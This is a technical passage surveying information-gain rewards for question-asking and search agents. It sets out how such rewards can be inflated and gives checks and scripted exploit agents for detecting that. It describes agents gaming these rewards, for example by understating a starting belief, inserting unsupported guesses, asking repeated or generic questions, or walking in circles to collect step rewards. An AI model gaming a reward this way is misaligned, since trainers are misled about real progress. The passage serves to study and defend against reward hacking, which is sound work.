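Suppose the model's weights are four numbers, one per animal, and the model gets probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. All four numbers start at zero, so each animal has probability ¼. The gradient of ln p_0(dog) is 0.75 for the dog's number and −0.25 for each of the others. One step of size 1 against this gradient cuts the dog's starting probability from 0.25 to 0.11, which adds 1.2 bits to the measured gain if the final belief stays the same.

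A trainer can block this route by stopping the gradient, which means treating the reward as a fixed number when computing the update. Hatamizadeh and colleagues do this for both of their scorers. The danger can be derived mathematically for any trainer who differentiates through the reward, but none of the training runs described here shows it happening.

Even with the gradient stopped, p_0 can drift, because the same weights produce the agent's questions and the readout. An update that reinforces good questions can therefore also change p_0. For example, teaching a model to search before it answers might make every immediate answer less likely, including the correct one. The average measured gain would then rise even if the questions got no better. A group baseline with a shared S_0 keeps this drop in p_0 from affecting which rollouts training reinforces, but it still misleads a trainer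 who uses the average gain to measure progress.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, give an example of a readout that failed after training. They trained a model only to search, then asked it at each stage to answer from the evidence so far. When asked what the East Sitting Hall in the White House was first used for, the model correctly answered at the end that it was a reception room, but its three intermediate answers were wrong. The first was that Congress had held its first full session, the second was "1792", and the third was "2,161,000", which it copied from an example in the prompt even though it had already retrieved the right passage.

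All three answers scored zero, so the measured gain was zero even though the search had succeeded. The readout had drifted in the sense that it no longer matched what the agent could do, but this drift understated the gain. This is also a single case, and there is no reading from the same readout before training to compare it with. Drift could also lower the starting belief and inflate the gain, but this example doesn't show that.

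### Training the evaluator alongside the searcher

Zhang and colleagues respond to this failure by training one model to do both jobs. After each search, the model answers the original question from the evidence so far, using a separate prompt. The score S_t is the word overlap (F1) between this answer and the correct one. The reward for the search is 0.5(S_t − S_(t−1)), and the reward for the agent's final answer is that answer's F1. The search rewards telescope to 0.5(S_T − S_0), without a closing term.

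The intermediate answers are also training examples, each with its own score S_t as the reward. A worse opening answer would raise the reward for the searches, but that answer's own reward is only S_0, so training does not push the model to make it worse.

Zhang and colleagues prefer written answers over token probabilities for two reasons. A readout prompt such as IGPO's includes a statement that the model has enough information, but the agent may not have reached that conclusion. Also, a trainer can't safely teach an evaluator to raise the probability of the correct answer, because the evaluator could memorize the answer instead of judging the evidence.

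But a written answer is only one sample from the model's belief, and accidental overlap can raise its F1 score. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the question asks for a film director's birthday, April 14, 1955. Before searching, the model answered "April 20, 1962" and scored 0.333 for naming the right month. After a search that returned the director's name but no birth date, it answered "April 14, 1950" and scored 0.667. Zhang and colleagues treat the increase as credit for finding the name. The name may have helped the model recall part of the date, or the improvement may have been luck.

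They compared evaluators on three sets of questions that need several facts, using a 7-billion-parameter model as the searcher:

| Source of the intermediate scores (final-answer F1) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, trained to evaluate | 60.62 | 59.69 | 30.73 |
| Same model, not trained to evaluate | 57.16 | 57.81 | 27.46 |
| Frozen 7-billion-parameter model | 57.65 | 57.93 | 27.88 |
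| Frozen GPT-4o | 57.38 | 58.82 | 28.24 |
| None, but the model still learns to evaluate | 58.80 | 58.64 | 27.62 |
| None, and no training to evaluate | 58.42 | 58.00 | 28.79 |

On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, search rewards from an evaluator that didn't learn alongside the agent were worse than no search rewards. Using GPT-4o, a much stronger model, as the evaluator didn't solve the problem. This suggests that a reward works better when it measures what the agent itself can do with the evidence.

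The comparison is weaker on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the paper's main results give the full method 58.14 instead of 59.69. The lower score would put it behind GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues ran no significance tests, so differences of a point or two are uncertain on all three datasets. The jointly trained evaluator gave the most accurate intermediate answers throughout training, and its lead was largest after the first search, when the evidence is usually incomplete.

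Over five datasets, the full method averaged an F1 of 50.0, compared with 45.9 for the best earlier agent in the comparison. The extra answers make up only 15% of the tokens the model generates, with an average of 2.76 answers per question at about 66 tokens each. This figure doesn't include the computation needed to reread the evidence for each answer.

### A frozen reference model

For *CIGPO*, Hao Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer HotpotQA questions by choosing documents from a fixed pool in at most three turns. The frozen reference model that supplies the readouts doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent can change the readouts only through the documents it chooses. Training already uses the reference model to keep the agent from changing too much, so the readouts require only some extra computation.

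Each document earns its measured gain, the final answer earns its F1, and malformed output receives −2. Dou normalizes the two kinds of reward separately and raises the weight on the gains from 0.1 to 0.3 during training. He then compared the total gains of 3,972 episodes by outcome:

| Outcome | Episodes | Mean total gain | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (F1 above 0.5) | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
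| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Malformed | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 |

The gains are in nats, so 4.06 means the correct answer became about 58 times as likely, and 2.10 about 8 times. The first three rows are in the order a useful score should produce. Dou cautions that easier questions could explain this order, since they may lead to both larger gains and more correct answers. He also reports a mean of about 8 for individual gains, which can't describe these episodes because their totals average 3.2.

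Episodes in which the agent answered incorrectly still gained 2.10, so the documents often helped the reference model anyway. Malformed episodes, which produced no usable answer, gained more than incorrect ones. They also had more turns, so the agent may have read more. Dou suggests excluding malformed turns from the comparison of gains.

*Dr. Free* (2026) applies a stricter rule to a model that writes question-answer pairs. It rewards the model for information gain only if the pair has the highest format score and the evidence supports it. The method also compares the answer's likelihood under the full evidence with its likelihood under shortcuts, such as a single passage. In the paper's examples, this comparison turns some positive gains negative because the shortcut alone made the answer likely.

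Training with CIGPO raised F1 from 0.252 to 0.518. With the outcome reward alone, F1 reached 0.430 after 50 steps, then fell to zero as every output became malformed. Every rollout in a group then received the same reward, −2, which left no training signal. With CIGPO, as with IGPO, the gains kept the rewards within a group different.

That makes the result weak evidence for this particular score. Dou notes that any reward with enough variation might have prevented the collapse. Dou also ran each method only once. Each group had two rollouts, so two malformed outputs are enough to remove the signal. The share of exactly correct answers also fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200, although F1 was still rising.

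### Exact and separate calculators

When a task has a known list of answers and known rules, a program can calculate the correct probabilities from the replies. The agent can't influence this belief through its weights or its wording. But the program may reward the agent for evidence the agent can't use. In the animal game, a yes to "Does its name contain the letter o?" leaves the dog and the owl, so the program gives the question 1 bit. A language model that processes each name as a single token may fail to identify which names contain an o, in which case its own belief would hardly change.

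A calculator also needs a correct model of the task. Marom and Rosman, in *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, study a related case in which the beliefs are about rewards rather than a hidden answer. A critic separate from the agent starts with an estimate of the reward for each move, updates it by Bayes' rule, and gives the agent the current estimate as its reward. Suppose the initial estimate for a move is 3, the true reward is −1, and the initial estimate counts as much as ten observations. The agent receives 3 at first, 1 after ten observations and −0.96 after 1,000.

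Marom and Rosman prove that Q-learning still finds the best policy if, among other conditions, the critic's beliefs don't rule out the true reward distribution. The guarantee doesn't hold without that condition. In question asking, the danger is a user whose replies don't follow the calculator's rules. If the user believes a bat is a bird, an honest reply will make the calculator rule out the right answer, and the log score will be minus infinity.

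### How the agent's own text moves the readout

Any readout that includes the whole conversation also depends on what the agent wrote. Suppose the agent has heard that the animal is a mammal, but then writes that it has no idea what the animal is. If this lowers the probability of "dog" from ½ to ⅛, the score falls by 2 bits, which the agent regains when the next reply identifies the dog. As with a false report between questions, the fall and recovery cancel under exact telescoping, so the agent gains only if the trainer leaves out the fall.

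A rise that lasts until the end, however, affects the total reward. Suppose that, after the reply about mammals, the agent writes that the animal must be the dog and asks nothing more. This raises the dog's probability from ½ to 0.9 and lowers the cat's to 0.1. The agent gains 0.85 bits that no reply justified if the answer is the dog, and loses 2.32 bits if it is the cat.

An agent that was really undecided would lose 0.74 bits on average by guessing, so a proper score discourages blind guesses. But guessing raises the average score if the agent is right more than 73% of the time. An agent that knew more than the readout showed, and was right 90% of the time, would gain 0.53 bits on average without learning anything from a reply.

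The final score shows that a rise was unsupported only if the belief was wrong. If the guess was right, S_T − S_0 is the same as if a reply had revealed the answer. The risk is higher when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions, because it may remember the answers. IGPO takes its readout after both the reasoning and the search results, so a correct guess in the reasoning counts as a gain from the search. Training then reinforces a search that contributed nothing, although the agent did answer correctly.

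*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that search agents often form a guess from memory and use retrieval mainly to confirm it. Its method, CIPO, measures whether search results affect what the agent does next. It computes the log-probability of the agent's next piece of reasoning and next query twice, once normally and once with the latest search results masked. Masking stops the model from using those results but leaves the rest of the conversation in place. The reward is the per-token difference between the two log-probabilities, which is near zero if the agent would have written the same thing without those results.

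Guo and colleagues report that training with both this reward and the outcome reward made guess-first reasoning less common. The reward is not a belief score, because it doesn't involve the correct answer. It also doesn't telescope. An agent could probably raise it by copying sentences from the search results, since those sentences are much more likely when the results are visible.

The trainer can instead hide the agent's text from the readout, as Dou does. This is harder for an agent that asks questions, because a reply of "yes" means nothing without the question, and the question can contain a guess, as in "Is it a mammal, like a dog?" Another program could restate each question and reply as a plain fact, such as "The animal is a mammal", and the trainer could take the readout from these facts alone. The score would then ignore unsupported guesses, but it would also give the agent no credit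 for reasoning correctly from the replies.

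## Checking a training run for inflated gains

A rising average reward doesn't show whether an agent has learned to ask better questions. Five checks can help a trainer find out. Most need only three records from each episode: the scores S_t before any clipping or rescaling, the rewards used in training, and the transcript.

The table below uses invented numbers to compare a model before training with three later checkpoints, each from a different run. The game has 1,024 equally likely words, so an honest starting belief gives each word the same probability and scores −10 bits. In the first run, the model learned to ask better questions. In the second, it learned to lower its starting score. In the third, the trainer set negative improvements to zero, and the model learned to lower its score and then raise it again.

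| Average per game (invented numbers) | Before training | Honest improvement | Lowered start | Clipped loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for questions (bits) | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Starting score, S_0 | −10 | −10 | −13 | −10 |
| Final score, S_T | −6 | −3 | −6 | −6 |
| S_T − S_0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Reward minus (S_T − S_0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Questions | 12 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| Games won | 20% | 45% | 20% | 20% |
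| Gain measured by a frozen outside model | 3.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All three runs reach the same average reward. Checking whether the rewards add up to S_T − S_0 exposes the clipped loop but not the lowered start, where they do. Plotting the starting score exposes the lowered start. The win rate and the outside model show that something is wrong in both runs, but they don't identify the problem.

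### Add up the rewards

For each episode, add the rewards for the questions, undo any overall weight, and subtract S_T − S_0. Leave out the outcome reward and any penalties. It's best to do this for each episode separately, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in an average. The pattern of the gaps usually points to the cause:

| Gap | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Equals the sum of all the falls in score | Negative improvements set to zero |
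| Negative, but only in episodes with a large rise | A cap on improvements |
| Proportional to the number of questions | An average subtracted from every reward |
| Depends on the scores in between | Discounting, or a separate standard deviation for each turn |
| Begins at a model update and grows with the number of questions | Two versions of the model scoring the same step |
| Equals −S_T | A closing term |

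A gap of zero is correct if the trainer only wants the best final belief. If the trainer wants exact shaping, the rewards should add up to −S_0, so a gap of zero means the closing term is missing.

Some methods create a gap on purpose. *TRACE* (2026), which trains agents that use tools over many turns, starts from a one-step credit that telescopes exactly. It then spreads credit over several steps and ties it to the final outcome, so the credits no longer telescope exactly. A trainer using such a method can check the one-step part first and then account for each later change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward normalization among the areas where theoretical guarantees and implementations often diverge.

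### Plot the starting score separately

The next check uses a fixed set of prompts that the model doesn't train on. At every checkpoint, the trainer measures the starting score on these prompts with the same readout, then has the model play the games and measures the final score. If the agent states its beliefs, the trainer should sample several opening statements per prompt.

The change in the average gain is the change in S_T minus the change in S_0. In the lowered-start run, this is 0 − (−3) = 3 bits, so the whole increase comes from the worse start. In the honest run, it is 3 − 0 = 3 bits, all from a better final score. So if the gain rises while the starting score falls and the final score stays flat, the gain is inflated, whether the agent misstated its belief or the readout drifted. Conversely, a model that learns which secrets are common will start with a better score, so its gain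 may shrink even though it plays better.

The closest published example is a training plot by Li, Zhang and colleagues in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026). They train a small model to write queries for a customer-service agent, which can ask the user or look things up with tools. The reward is the rise in the log-likelihood of the user's true goal or of the correct next action. They plot the log-likelihoods before and after the query separately, so a reader can see which one changes. All the queries in a group share the same "before" value, so a fall in it would inflate only the average gain.

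Auzina and colleagues instead plot a normalized log-probability of the secret word. Some normalizations can make two curves start at the same point even if one model had a worse starting belief, so raw values are safer for this check.

### Compare the gain with success

If the gain is real, the agent should usually solve more tasks. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this idea to test reward functions that a language model writes for agents in small grid worlds. Their program gives a warning if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. One generated reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

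The warning can also be wrong. In a small test with three runs per setting, switching it off raised success on one task from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made the language model rewrite rewards that already worked. On the same task, success was 100% when agents practised for 800 episodes before each diagnosis, but 40% with 500 episodes and 49% with 300. Intermediate rewards should rise before success does, so a high gain with few successes is normal early in training. A gain that keeps rising for a long time while success stays flat is more suspicious.

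If reward and success are both flat, training may have stalled. When the outcome-only run in *CIGPO* collapsed, for example, its logged policy loss was exactly zero.

The success rate itself can be inflated. In Auzina and colleagues' Twenty Questions game, the agent wins as soon as it mentions the secret word in a question. The trained agent learned to put several candidates into one question, for example by asking whether the word is a vegetable such as a carrot, an onion or a potato. This strategy is sensible under those rules, but the win rate then overstates how often the agent would succeed if it could name only one word at a time. A city-guessing test used a stricter rule, and a program checked for multiple guesses. In that test, the larger agent still beat the one trained with a single reward per game by 12.6 percentage points.

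### Compare the gain with the number and kind of questions

Clipping or subtracting a negative average can make the reward grow with the length of the conversation. To see whether the extra questions help, the trainer can cut finished conversations short at several points and ask for an answer at each one. *BALAR* (2026) does this after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 rounds, and accuracy rose at every step on two sets of problems. *BALAR* also plots how much uncertainty the questions have removed so far.

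If the measured gain keeps growing after accuracy has levelled off, the later questions may be useless, or they may be making the agent's confidence more accurate without changing its answers. The trainer should read some of them before deciding which.

Looking at which questions earn the most reward also helps. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards an agent when a reply changes the probability of what the agent does next. This could encourage broad questions like "Could you tell me more?", which draw long replies without finding the missing detail. To test for this, the paper sorts a customer-support agent's questions into targeted ones, which ask for something specific such as an order number, and generic ones. It compares the full method with a version that lacks its "gate", which lowers the weight of the information reward when the outcome rewards in a group already differ.

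| | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top tenth of turns by reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top tenth | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, conversations grew longer and generic questions accounted for a larger share of the highest rewards. Length alone doesn't explain the shift toward generic questions, because among turns with similar response lengths, targeted questions earned 0.319 more than generic ones when the gate was on but 0.055 less when it was off.

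The same paper compares the rewards for useful and useless actions. Useful actions received an average reward of 0.380, while useless ones, such as repeated questions and invalid tool calls, received 0.017. These results come from one benchmark and a reward that doesn't score beliefs about a true answer, but the same comparison would work for rewards based on score improvements.

### Score the same episodes with an outside model

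The trainer can then use one frozen model, such as a copy from before training, to score the transcripts from every checkpoint. In the invented example, the outside model measures a larger gain only for the honest run.

The two models can disagree even when the gains aren't inflated, because the trained model may have learned to interpret replies that the outside model can't use. This explanation is plausible if the success rate has also risen; otherwise, inflation is more likely.

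The trainer should then remove the agent's commentary, keep only the questions and replies, and score the episodes again. If the gain shrinks a lot, much of it came from the agent's own text. That text may contain sound reasoning or an unsupported guess, so the trainer again has to read some examples. *GuessingGame* (2025) similarly uses a separate model, which reads only the latest question and answer and updates a belief that starts out empty, so the agent never states a starting belief. However, this method measures how far the belief moves, not whether it moves towards the truth.

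Guesses inside the questions remain even then. A derivation in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests a test. The reward there is the rise in the log-probability of the user's true goal G after question Q and answer A, given the earlier context x. The user's goal is fixed before the agent asks, so the derivation assumes that the question alone doesn't change its probability:

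P(G | x, Q) = P(G | x).

By Bayes' rule, the reward is then log(P(A | G, Q, x)/P(A | Q, x)). It is large if the answer is much more likely under the true goal than in general.

A language model's readout may not satisfy this assumption. "Is it a mammal, like a dog?" may raise the probability of "dog" just because the word now appears in the text. The trainer can check for this by taking an extra readout after the question but before the reply. Suppose the score is −2 bits before the question, −1.2 after it and −1 after the reply. The measured gain is 1 bit, but 0.8 of it came from the wording of the question. Averaged over many questions, the gain before the reply should be close to zero, unless the agent knows something that the scoring model doesn't and reveals it by what it asks.

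### Run scripted agents through the reward code

A trainer can look for flaws in the reward before training by writing simple agents that try to exploit it. For the game with four equally likely animals, the trainer could write four agents that all ask the same two halving questions and finish with the right answer. The first reports its probabilities honestly throughout. The second begins by giving one animal a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The third reports ⅛ and ⅞ for the two animals left after the first reply. The fourth is honest but asks its first question twice.

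The table shows each agent's average reward, in bits, under three designs. In the last, the trainer subtracts an average improvement of −0.5 from each question's reward.

| Scripted agent | Plain improvements, stated start | Fixed start, falls set to zero | Fixed start, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| False opening statement | 4.99 | 2 | 3 |
| False report between questions | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
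| Repeated question | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

Each design has a flaw that only one of the dishonest or wasteful agents exposes, so a single script isn't enough. With plain improvements and a fixed start, all four agents would earn 2 bits. If any script earns more than the honest agent, the trainer should treat that as a fault in the reward, even if no trained model has found the exploit yet.

The scripts have to run through the same code as the real agent, in groups that also contain honest episodes, because normalization depends on the rest of the group. The trainer should also check how much credit goes to the words of a false statement, because this can differ even when the totals are equal.

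*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes a more general version of this test: if people agree that one course of events is better than another, the reward function should rank it higher. Few people would say that an agent did better because it began with a false belief, so the reward function should not rank it higher for that. The paper also warns that adjusting a reward until the agent performs well can have unexamined consequences. A trainer who changes the cap or the normalization should therefore rerun all the scripts.

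*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends tests for profitable cycles and for shaping rewards that leak through the end of an episode. It also suggests training with deliberately bad shaping signals. Such tests can find only the faults someone thought to look for, so they don't replace the checks on the trained model.

### The missing experiment on understated beliefs

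No published experiment seems to have measured whether a question-asking agent learns to understate its starting belief. The closest evidence is work on self-correction, where rewarding only improvement made some models' first programs worse. Li and colleagues' curves come from token probabilities, so they can't show what a model would do if it stated its own starting belief.

A direct test needs a game in which the correct starting belief is known and isn't uniform. The puzzles in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* would suit this test because their simulator calculates exact probabilities. The experimenter could reveal some evidence before the first question, so that one answer has a probability of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each. The model would state its belief, ask its questions and state its belief again. Both statements would have to give probabilities, since the lists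 in the original method can't express a belief of 0.7.

Four copies of the same model would then train on different rewards:

- S_T − S_0, with the starting belief stated by the model
- the same reward, plus S_0 − c for the opening statement
- S_T − S_0, with the exact starting belief from the simulator
- S_T alone

The main measure would be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the simulator's starting belief to the stated one, computed on the same openings at every checkpoint. It is zero if the model infers the right belief from the evidence and reports it accurately, and 0.64 bits in the 0.7 example if the model reports a uniform belief instead. If the incentive matters in practice, the divergence should grow under the first reward and grow less, or not at all, under the other three.

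A model that misunderstands the evidence would also have a positive divergence. To check for this, the experimenter can copy the conversation just after the evidence appears and ask for an immediate answer, without any reward. If the model usually picks the most likely answer there but gives each answer a probability of ¼ in the real game, its stated probabilities leave out information it can extract from the evidence.

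A negative result would be hard to interpret if the model never tried a false opening. A second version of the experiment could start with a model already taught to open falsely in a few percent of games. Training should make these openings more common under the first reward. Under the second reward, they should become rarer if the training method credits the opening statement with only its own reward.

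The experimenter should also vary whether the model can see its opening statement later, since the prompt in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* includes the model's previous estimate. Hiding the statement keeps a false opening from misleading the model, so it is easier to see whether the reward alone encourages understatement.
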